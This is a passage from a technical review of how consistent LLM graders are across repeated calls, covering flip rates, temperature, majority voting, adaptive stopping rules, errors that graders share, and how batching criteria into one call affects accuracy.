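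This suggests that the model comes to a near-tie on these items and goes either way from one call to the next. Occasional glitches in a firm verdict would instead produce mostly nine-to-one splits. The near-tie could arise in the explanation, which these judges wrote before the verdict. Whatever the cause, the wavering items look much like items sampled with p spread widely between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero leaves most items unanimous but doesn't make the rest nearly unanimous.

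Most of the flipping had no effect on Ayyagari's model rankings. For every judge, the same model came first in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. The order below first place was less stable. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the run pairs. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, despite its tiny flip rate, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few verdicts were enough to swap them.

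Much of this order would be uncertain even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Ayyagari resampled the prompts to check which neighboring models could be reliably told apart with a benchmark of that size. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard could not be, and the number was still six after Ayyagari removed the variation between runs. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, that variation added at most one pair to those that the choice of prompts already made impossible to separate reliably.

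Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes of the flips. All the judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari didn't rule out caching. Caching would make every judge look steadier than it is, and if it happened more often for Haiku, it would also exaggerate the gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. Gemini ran with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, the lowest the platform allows, and Ayyagari doesn't know whether a normal budget would make it more or less stable.

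Haiku's consistency also seems to depend on what it is comparing. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, it compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, and its run-pair disagreement was 2.9%. That is more than 20 times the figure in the main study, where the opponent was always the older GPT-4. Answers from two related models are probably harder to tell apart. The pilot also let the judge write its verdict as free text, while the main study enforced a fixed format, which may explain some of the difference.

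### A safety test at the default setting

Ayyagari and Yagubyan chose their temperatures deliberately, but some graders run at the provider's default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2026) developed to help companies test the safety of AI systems. The code called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.

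Tamba found that items near the boundary between pass and fail changed verdict across identical runs, with disagreement on single items of up to about 50% over 20 runs. That is close to an even split under either definition of flip rate, since ten passes and ten fails give a minority share of 50% and a run-pair disagreement of 53%. The verdicts on these items depended heavily on chance, yet developers may use such verdicts to decide whether to deploy a system.

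Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model sizes and five sampling configurations. One or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict with top-k set to 1, which leaves only the most probable token to draw from. This is a stronger test than temperature zero because it rules out a small positive temperature on the provider's side as the cause, provided the service applied the setting as documented.

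Tamba's seven borderline items can't show how often ordinary criteria flip. LifeSearch's 402 criteria suggest a flip rate of a few percent or less for a strong current grader at temperature zero. But a release check is most sensitive to verdicts near the boundary, like those Tamba tested. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report grader disagreement next to the scores, so that users can see when a pass came from an unstable verdict.

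### Studies that find little effect

Two other experiments seem to show that temperature hardly matters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. One measure, intra-pair instability, captures inconsistent preferences between two answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the harder test set, it was 0.378 or 0.379 at every temperature. A second measure, which captures preferences that don't fit any single ranking, was also nearly constant.

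These are averages over a whole dataset, so they can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If a judge is inconsistent on 38 of 100 pairs in each run, the score is 0.38 whether or not they are the same 38 pairs each time. The result is good evidence that the benchmark's scores don't depend on the temperature, but little evidence about whether a particular verdict would stay the same in a repeat run.

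*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured both kinds of stability in one experiment. Its judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the rank correlation between a response's average score and the level the researchers had assigned it stayed at about 0.88.

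Averaging five scores removes more than half of the noise, and the responses came from three widely separated levels, so the remaining noise seldom changed their order. A researcher comparing groups of responses could use this judge at any of the three temperatures. But the difference between 0.07 and 1.01 matters to someone who has to accept or reject a single response based on one score.

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies and the ones that find substantial flipping therefore comes from differences in what they measure. The rest comes largely from differences in the share of items that are close calls. With the same grader at the same temperature, verdicts will flip far more often when comparing well-matched responses or judging borderline safety cases than when checking whether a report gives a particular date.

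### What a vote at temperature zero samples

Some verdicts still flip at temperature zero, which is a possible reason to vote there too. Yagubyan's minimum standard for a reproducible evaluation is a majority over at least ten trials at temperature zero. But the evidence for that number comes from how quickly majorities settled at temperature 1. Verdicts at zero are drawn from a different distribution, so their majorities may not settle at the same rate.

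Nine calls at temperature 1 sample nine lines of reasoning, while nine calls at temperature 0 follow the same one unless a small numerical difference, such as rounding that varies with the server's load, changes a token. At zero, the grader with three openings returns "no" all nine times, and a thousand more votes would not show that it returns "yes" 60% of the time when sampled.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents for clinical tasks, shows that this variation can depend entirely on server load. The researchers ran two small open-weight models on their own hardware and sent 20 identical greedy requests in each of 12 test conditions. When they sent the requests one at a time, all 20 completions matched in every condition, so a majority vote over them would have given the same verdict as a single request. When the server was also handling other requests, four of the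 12 conditions produced more than one distinct completion.

Votes on a busy server can vary without being independent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3 8B with greedy decoding in five situations. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, with 31 or 127 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed prompts. In a batch of eight copies, it differed from the 58th token onward. A single prompt doesn't show how often this happens, but an evaluator who requests eight votes at once could create such a batch. The batch could then change all eight votes in the same way, and they would agree for that reason.

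Shared disturbances make extra votes much less useful. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of votes, nine votes are only as precise as 1.8 independent votes. Nobody outside a hosted service can work out the correlation in advance, because it depends on how the service groups requests and what else it is processing.

Even if the disturbances were independent, the vote would not estimate how often the grader says "yes" when sampled. Suppose the opening that leads to "no" has a probability of 0.3501, and the two that lead to "yes" have 0.3500 and 0.2999. The grader says "yes" 65% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, rounding decides between the first two openings. If the server's arithmetic favors "no" when few requests are running and "yes" when many are, nine votes at night could all be "no" and nine at midday all "yes", so the vote fraction would depend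 on server load.

Repeated calls at temperature zero are still useful as a warning, because a split shows that the verdict rests on a near-tie somewhere in the model's output, which is a good reason to look at the criterion again. Unanimity is less informative, since a grader with p = 0.6 can be unanimous at zero for the less likely verdict in its own distribution. An evaluator who wants to average over the grader's reasoning has to sample it at a temperature above zero. The choice of temperature can then determine the verdict, because with enough votes the grader with three openings settles on "yes" above about 0.42 and on "no" below it.

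## How fast verdicts settle as votes are added

An evaluator who samples above temperature zero has to choose how many votes to take. Yagubyan measured how quickly majorities settle, using the experiment in which two OpenAI judges each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times. For each judge and question, Yagubyan drew K of the 50 votes at random and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50, repeating this 500 times for every K from 1 to 50.

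One vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. About three votes were enough for 90%, 11 for 95% and 20 for 97%. The number needed depended heavily on how steady the judges were on a question:

| Questions, by average minority share | Votes for 90% | Votes for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 questions below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 questions at 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

The abstract mentions 15 votes for the less stable questions right after giving the 95% level, but in the table 15 votes reach only 90%. The table also lists three votes as the number needed to reach 95% on the more stable questions, which is hard to explain. Their minority share averaged 2.9%, so a single vote should already match the majority about 97% of the time.

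### Why the average hides the close questions

Under the binomial formula, errors on a single clear criterion should fall very quickly as votes are added. If every question had a minority share of 13.4%, three votes would miss the more common verdict 4.9% of the time, and 11 votes would miss it less than 0.2% of the time. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error falls much more slowly, approaching 0.4/√n as the number of votes n grows.

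Yagubyan's curve starts at the slow rate. Going from one vote to three cut misses by a quarter, the same proportion an even spread predicts, from 13.4% to about 10%. With 11 votes, misses were still about 5%.

The appendix to Yagubyan's paper explains why, because it lists the minority share for each judge on each question. That makes 58 cases. One is unusual, since its leading verdict was a tie with only 44% of the votes. Putting the other 57 into the binomial formula gives these rates of agreement with the most common verdict:

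| Votes | 47 cases with a minority share of 0–32% | 10 cases with a minority share of 36–46% | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 59% | 87% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% | 91% |
| 11 | 99% | 72% | 94% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 80% | 96% |

The last column roughly matches the published curve, but it describes neither group of cases. Most cases are nearly settled after three votes, while the ten closest are still unreliable after 25. Those ten produce 57% of the misses with one vote and 90% with 11. An evaluator who takes 11 votes on every question because the average is 95% will make about ten unnecessary calls on most questions and still have too few votes on the rest.

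### Limits of the 50-vote reference

The reference verdict comes from the same 50 calls as the smaller samples, which makes close questions look more settled than they are. Suppose a judge is equally likely to return either verdict on a question. Fifty calls will typically produce a lopsided result such as 28 to 22, and 11 votes drawn from those 50 will match that majority about two-thirds of the time. Eleven new calls would match it only half the time. A fairer test would compare the majority of 11 votes with the majority of the other 39.

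The "more than 50" entry also shows that the reference is only an estimate. The entry is possible only if Yagubyan drew votes with replacement, because a sample of 50 drawn without replacement would contain all the original votes and match the reference every time. The curve is therefore calculated as if the observed split were the judge's true probability, although 50 calls leave a standard error of about seven percentage points when p is near one half.

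The votes are also preferences between well-matched responses shown in random order, not verdicts on single criteria. They probably include more close calls than verdicts on an ordinary rubric would, and some of the flips may come from the changing order.

The curve is for temperature 1, but Yagubyan uses it to justify vote counts at temperature zero. In a separate test at zero, a single call matched the ten-vote majority about 95% of the time on average, while reaching that level at temperature 1 took 11 votes. Elsewhere, Yagubyan suggests only three to five repetitions at zero.

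### Flip rates on individual criteria

Rubric graders are usually steadier than Yagubyan's judges. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 check 400 code changes five times each against rubrics of about ten criteria. The five verdicts on a criterion differed in 4.8% of cases. With medium reasoning effort, the rate rose to 6.9%, and the grader wrote about ten times as many tokens.

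*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports an even steadier grader. Claude Opus 4.5 made 510 criterion checks on answers about codebases, and its verdicts differed across five runs on only 0.8% of them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), the rate of disagreement varied with the model that wrote the criteria. GPT-5's verdicts differed between runs on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3 32B. Each model wrote only 100 of the criteria, so chance could account for part of the gap. The researchers attribute the low rates to instructions that each criterion should be self-contained and test one thing.

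Verdicts tend to split more often on criteria that call for judgment. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) puts around 100 criteria about a financial report into one prompt. Over three runs, 9.0% of the verdicts split, including 6.9% of those on following instructions and 10.0% of those on insight.

In education, Deng and colleagues' strictest threshold required all ten grades of an answer to agree. When the only possible grades were correct and incorrect, 85.6% of answers met this threshold. With five possible grades, only 54% did.

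The split rate rises with the number of runs, while the chance that two calls disagree stays the same. With three binary verdicts, the chance of disagreement is two-thirds of the split rate. With five, it is between 40% and 60% of the split rate, because four of the ten pairs disagree in a 4–1 split and six disagree in a 3–2 split.

| Study | Grader | Runs | Items with a split | Chance that two calls disagree |
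|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE Atlas* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0.8% | 0.3–0.5% |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Sonnet's criteria | GPT-5 | 5 | 2% | 0.8–1.2% |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Qwen's criteria | GPT-5 | 5 | 9% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Gerek and colleagues, no reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 5 | 4.8% | 1.9–2.9% |
| Gerek and colleagues, medium reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 5 | 6.9% | 2.8–4.1% |
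| *FinResearchBench II* | LLM grader | 3 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, two grades | Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 | 14.4% | 3.5–7.7% |

Some graders change their verdicts far more often. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that up to one verdict in six changed between two identical runs of GPT-5.5. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a grader checked 242 spreadsheet tasks three times, and its verdict changed on 14.5–16.5% of them when the files contained formulas without their computed values. The grader sometimes worked out the formulas and sometimes relied on outdated values. A majority vote would only have reflected whichever it did more often, whereas recalculating the files gives it the correct values every time.

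These flips can matter little for an overall result. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade the same answers from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on two different days. Some individual comparisons changed between win, tie and loss, but the overall conclusions held, and the two rankings of error types had a correlation of 0.81.

More runs don't make the individual calls more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. On their binary summary labels, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. It didn't change significantly when they used up to ten runs instead of three. This is expected, because extra runs just measure the agreement between single calls more precisely. The verdict becomes steadier only when the runs are combined by majority vote.

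### What the split votes imply for the rate

Deng and colleagues' results help show how quickly majorities would settle on such items. If the grader always gave the same verdict on most answers and p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the remaining, uncertain answers, every tally from 0–10 to 10–0 would be equally common among the uncertain ones. Nine of the 11 possible tallies are splits, and 14.4% of all answers had a split, so about 17.6% would be uncertain. One in 11 of those, or 1.6% of all answers, would be tied 5–5. The actual figure was 1.8%.

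The wavering items in Ayyagari's tests were also broadly split. In both studies, most items appear settled, while a small group follows the slow rate. On Deng and colleagues' answers, one call would miss the modal verdict about 4.4% of the time, three votes 3.3% and nine votes 2.2%. For Gerek and colleagues' grader without reasoning, the same method gives a miss rate of 1.8% with one call and 0.9% with nine, so eight extra calls per criterion would correct about one verdict in 100 to the modal verdict.

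### Stopping once the result is decided

An evaluator can skip some of these calls without changing any final verdict, because three matching verdicts settle a vote over five calls. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calls this locking and extends it to questions with more than two answers, where voting can stop once only one answer can still finish first.

With q = 1 − p, the vote ends after three calls if all three agree, which has probability p³ + q³. It ends after four if one of the first three differs and the fourth gives the leading verdict its third vote. It takes all five if the first four split evenly. The expected number of calls is

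$$3(p^3+q^3) + 4\cdot 3pq(p^2+q^2) + 5\cdot 6p^2q^2$$

Suppose voting stops once three verdicts agree, with a limit of five calls, and each call returns the more common verdict with probability p. At p = 0.95, voting ends after three calls 85.8% of the time, after four 12.9% of the time and after five 1.4% of the time, for an average of 3.2 calls. The average rises to 4.1 at p = 0.6 and is about the same for an evenly split criterion, which is the worst case.

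Making one call at a time is slow. The evaluator can instead send three together and add the other two only if the first three disagree. The verdict is the same as with five votes, and the average number of calls rises slightly, to 3.3 at p = 0.95 and 4.4 at p = 0.6.

### Adding votes only where the first ones split

Larger savings require stopping before the result is certain. A simple rule is to take three votes, accept the verdict if they agree, and otherwise continue up to nine. The table compares this rule with limits of five and nine votes, where voting stops early only if the remaining votes can't change the result. Each cell gives the average number of calls and how often the final verdict differs from the modal verdict.

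| Rule | p = 0.95 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 3.2 calls, 0.1% | 3.6 calls, 5.8% | 4.1 calls, 31.7% |
| Up to 9 | 5.3 calls, under 0.01% | 6.2 calls, 2.0% | 7.4 calls, 26.7% |
| 3, then up to 9 if they split | 3.5 calls, 0.02% | 4.9 calls, 2.4% | 6.4 calls, 27.3% |

The three-vote check saves about one to two calls compared with always allowing nine, and adds little error. But it can stop on the less common verdict if the first three votes happen to agree on it. At p = 0.6, this happens on 6.4% of attempts, since the first three votes are unanimous 28% of the time and 23% of those are for the less common verdict. Raising the limit from nine votes to 100 can't reduce this figure, because the rule has already stopped. If the rule stopped when the first two votes matched, the figure would be 16%.

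A stopping rule can also require more evidence after a disagreement. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a method called Adaptive-Consistency, which starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After each vote, it calculates the probability that the current leader would win with unlimited votes. Three matching votes give 93.8% and four give 96.9%, so with a 95% threshold the rule stops after four votes if they all agree. With one dissenting vote it stops at 6–1, and with two it stops at 8–2.

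The 95% is an average over all values of p, so it isn't guaranteed for a particular close criterion. Checking after every vote also creates many chances to stop on a temporary lead. With no limit on calls, the rule will eventually declare a winner even if p is exactly one half. *BARS* (2026) describes several alternatives, including one with a statistical guarantee that holds whenever the rule stops. Another stops when the last k answers match, with k set from two to four. With k = 2 and no limit on calls, a criterion with p = 0.6 gets its less common verdict 34% of the time, compared with 40% for a single call.

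Sequential rules can also fail when their statistical model is wrong. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated judges that score responses from 1 to 5. On some items, one judge's scores clustered at both ends of the scale, which one of the statistical models couldn't represent well. The adaptive method concentrated its calls on those items, so its uncertainty intervals narrowed around the wrong answer sooner and contained the true result only 13–23% of the time. Binary verdicts can't have that problem, but correlated votes could make a sequential rule fail in a similar way. If a cache returns the first answer four times, Adaptive-Consistency will treat it as four independent votes and stop.

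### Choosing the number of votes

Yagubyan recommends at least 10 votes for reproducibility, 20 for publication and 50 for decisions such as releasing a model. Ayyagari asks for at least five runs so that leaderboards can publish a confidence interval for the flip rate, not to produce a majority verdict.

One call per criterion is usually enough for an average over a large benchmark. In *Benchmark Factory*, repeated runs explained almost none of the variation in scores, while differences between tasks explained 65–73% and the choice of grader 11–24%. Gerek and colleagues found that writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score about four times as much as grading it again with the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1). Averaging five gradings instead of one would reduce the combined standard deviation only from about 0.083 to 0.081.

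Adding votes matters more when one verdict can change a decision. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion in the rubric. Suppose 20 criteria are relevant, and the result on each differs from the grader's most common verdict 1.8% of the time. If these misses are independent, about 30% of submissions will have at least one miss. With nine votes and a miss rate of 0.9%, this falls to about 16%.

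For decisions like these, an evaluator could take three votes on every criterion and continue to nine only where those three disagree. Yagubyan proposes using more votes, with five to ten to find the close questions and 20 to 50 on those. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a similar idea at the UK AI Security Institute with repeated evaluation trials instead of grader votes. On an evaluation with 200 items and ten repetitions, stopping when estimates were precise enough removed 57–97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions.

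Some criteria will still be close after the last vote. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand, a 5–4 result has only a 62% chance of matching the modal verdict. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that passes an input to a more specialized reviewer when adaptive sampling reaches its limit without a clear answer.

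## Whether more votes make the verdict correct

A majority vote makes the grader's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether that verdict is right or wrong. Suppose a grader treats the coding assistant's refusal to share a key as proof that it kept its instructions hidden, and therefore matches the gold label on only 40% of calls. By the binomial formula, a majority of nine calls is right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 calls about 2% of the time. The extra calls cost more and make the final verdict wrong more often, even though it looks more reliable.

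Let c be the probability that one call matches the gold label. Going from one vote to three changes the probability of a correct verdict by

$$3c^2 - 2c^3 - c = c(1-c)(2c-1)$$

As Condorcet's theorem predicts, this is positive when c is above one half and negative when it is below. The largest gain, at c = 0.79, and the largest loss, at c = 0.21, are both 9.6 percentage points. With unlimited votes, a grader's accuracy becomes the share of criteria on which c is above one half. For example, a grader with c = 0.95 on 80% of criteria and c = 0.10 on the rest is right on 78% of single calls, and unlimited votes would raise that only to 80%.

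### Votes tested against human labels

Peng and colleagues tested voting on RuVerBench, their benchmark of 2,458 criterion checks with human labels. In 1,615 of the checks, the grader reads a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it reads the full record of a coding agent's session, averaging about 49,400 tokens. They took the criteria from published rubrics and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date to check against. Graders may therefore do worse on ordinary rubrics, which still contain such criteria.

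Only 145 of the 843 coding labels are "not satisfied", so a grader that always answered "satisfied" would be right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore score graders on balanced accuracy, which averages how often the grader passes responses that meet the criterion and how often it fails those that don't. A grader that always answered "satisfied" would score 50% on this measure. The researchers calculate balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria and average the results.

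Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best single-call score on research reports, 94.7, and GPT-5.4 had the best on coding sessions, 89.4. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best graders were about as accurate as a typical annotator.

The researchers tested voting on a fixed 20% of the benchmark, roughly 320 research checks and 170 coding checks. Each of six graders judged every check nine times at temperature 1. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with a single call.

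| Grader | Research, 3 votes | Research, 9 votes | Coding, 3 votes | Coding, 5 votes | Coding, 7 votes | Coding, 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.9 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
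| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |

On research reports, no grader gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. On coding sessions, the six graders gained an average of 1.6 points with three votes, 1.9 with five and 1.6 with nine. Most of the benefit therefore came with the first three to five votes, the range Peng and colleagues suggest starting with, although GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B kept improving up to nine.

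### Why GPT-OSS-120B got worse

On coding sessions, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. To explain this, Peng and colleagues grouped the coding criteria by how many of the grader's nine calls matched the gold label.

Voting brought accuracy close to 100% on the 80.2% of criteria where most calls were right. On the other 19.8%, where most calls were wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with a single call to 6.5% with three votes, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and zero with nine.

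The zero follows from how the researchers formed the groups. A criterion belongs to the 19.8% only if at most four of its nine calls were right, so its nine-vote majority must be wrong. A grader that tossed a coin would also score zero on a group formed this way. A fairer test would form the groups from one set of calls and take the majority over nine new calls.

The 10.5% is better evidence of consistent error. If the grader had been guessing, about 36% of its calls on the criteria that ended up in the "mostly wrong" group would still have been right. The actual figure is much lower, so GPT-OSS-120B usually returned the same wrong verdict on these criteria.

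However, the two groups don't fully explain the fall in the score. With seven votes, the grader was right on 99.6% of the first group and 2.4% of the second, or about 80.4% of all criteria. With nine votes, it was right on 80.2% overall. That difference is less than one criterion in the subset, yet balanced accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

The likely reason is the small number of negative labels. If the subset has the same share of them as the full coding set, it contains about 29. Planning, one of the four categories, has about 18 checks in the subset, of which perhaps three are negative. A wrong verdict on one of those three lowers the category's balanced accuracy by about 17 points and the overall score by about 4.2. A few criteria could therefore account for GPT-OSS-120B's entire loss and much of the other graders' gains. The experiment shows that voting can entrench errors, but it gives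 only a rough idea of the effect on a grader's score.

### Errors that persist across calls

Peng and colleagues examined wrong verdicts from several leading models and found two main kinds of error. Graders sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its coverage of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion required all information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted the report's stated time frame and missed older evidence in the text.

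In other cases, graders added requirements that weren't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that correctly described GitHub's filters for matches with public code because the answer didn't explicitly call them a necessary mitigation. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output under a criterion that required Chinese, reasoning that the user had written in English, and so in effect replaced one requirement with another.

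The researchers don't report how often each of these errors recurred in repeated calls, but they are likely to recur because they come from how the grader reads the criterion. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a math judge sometimes identified the student's key mistake but still gave too high a score. More votes won't help if the grader finds the mistake each time but doesn't deduct enough for it.

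Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured persistent errors directly in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026). Their models chose among three answers instead of two: a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. In one test, four models each judged one statement for each of 93 contracts. Each model judged each statement 12 times, three times with each of four versions of the request.

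| Model | Statements with 12 identical answers | Share of those that were correct | Share of all errors on statements with 12 identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 of 93 | 79.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 85.7% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 88.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 92.1% | 42.1% |

Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text, was the most consistent of the four models, but its unanimous verdicts were wrong most often. Even after 12 calls, 8–20% of the models' unanimous verdicts were wrong.

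In a separate test with 30 contracts, the researchers compared single calls with the majority of three identical requests. Voting tripled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on every statement, so voting could not change any of its verdicts. The results show little sign of a benefit, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

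A more consistent grader is not necessarily a better one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored each response three times. Llama 3 8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5 7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its scores correlated less strongly with human ratings.

Averaging over many responses doesn't correct a grader's errors when they favor one system over another. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), human votes established which system was better in 23 pairs. In 22 of those pairs, 25 verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 were enough to reproduce the human choice. In 16 pairs, another judge, Luna, didn't reliably reproduce it at any sample size tested, because it favored the other system or was too close to evenly split.

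### Errors that different graders share

Using several different graders instead of one would help if they made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. They conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion.

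These overlaps are still larger than chance would produce. If two graders each get 10% of the criteria wrong independently, at least one will be wrong on 19% of the criteria and both will be wrong on 1%, so the overlap is 1/19, or about 5%. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap this way, their graders' overlap was about three or four times what chance would produce at that error rate.

When one grader makes an error with high confidence, other graders seem especially likely to make it too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026. They collected Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in total. Of the other models' 252 verdicts on those items, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that 50.3% would have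 done so if the models' errors were independent, based on how often each model chose the same wrong answer on comparable items. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's wrong answer in 94.8% of their verdicts.

Most of the 84 errors involved rating scales with several levels. The researchers also tested binary criteria from HealthBench. On these, the models repeated Jev's error in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about ten were expected.

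Some of these shared errors may reflect doubtful labels. Several people had rated the item in 72 of the 84 errors, and they disagreed on 62 of those 72. This explanation is much weaker for HealthBench, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 items. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 regraded 40 proofs on which three judges had all disagreed with the human grader about whether the proof passed. Without seeing any earlier grades, it agreed with the judges on 18 of the 40. That doesn't prove the human grades wrong, but persistent disagreement with a gold label is sometimes a reason to recheck it.

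Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra graders. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choices between two responses. The judges were 91–93% accurate on RewardBench, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. By the same correlation formula that applies to repeated votes, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.36 across its panel of 21 judge configurations, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

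Graders can also share a tendency to be too strict or too lenient. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with human experts on rubric items and found that all three were stricter than the experts, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. A vote among judges with the same tendency would not remove it.

### Other ways to spend the calls

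An evaluator who has the budget for several calls per criterion should first put only one criterion in each call. Peng and colleagues tested larger batches on the same 20% subset. On coding sessions, putting two criteria in a call lowered Seed 2.0 Pro's score by 1.9 points, GLM-5.1's by 4.9 and Kimi K2.6's by 20.0. With five criteria, the losses were 25.8, 35.4 and 19.7 points respectively. Oddly, GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call but lost 15.4 with four, perhaps another effect of the small number of negative labels. On research reports, the changes were smaller, from −6.5 to +2.3 points.

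With 20 calls, an evaluator could grade each criterion of a 20-criterion coding rubric once in its own call, or put five criteria in each call and take five votes. Taking five votes gained at most 4.3 points, while the three graders above lost about 20 to 35 points when criteria were batched by five. The researchers didn't test voting on batched verdicts, which may be noisier and benefit more, but voting would have to recover a very large loss.

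Grading each criterion in a separate call also costs less than you would expect from the number of calls. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, it cost about 1.8 times as much as grading a whole rubric at once, for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three votes cost about three times as much as one. Most of the texts in these tests were short, so the ratio for separate calls could be higher for a coding session of 49,400 tokens that the grader has to reread for every criterion.

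Changing the prompt adds almost nothing to the cost of a call. Peng and colleagues tried a strict version, which told the grader to pass a response only if it explicitly and completely met the criterion, and a flexible one, which told it to accept equivalent wording. On coding sessions, the changes compared with the default prompt were:

| Grader | Nine votes | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
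| Kimi K2.6 | +2.7 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +4.0 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.8 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.6 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.6 | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.9 | +11.8 | −5.2 |

For the two weakest graders, one call with the strict prompt scored much better than nine with the default. For Kimi K2.6, the strict prompt lowered the score by more than voting raised it. The scoring method may exaggerate the strict prompt's benefits. In the full coding set, balanced accuracy gives each negative label almost five times the weight of a positive one, so a prompt that catches a few more violations can raise the score even if it wrongly fails a larger number of acceptable responses.

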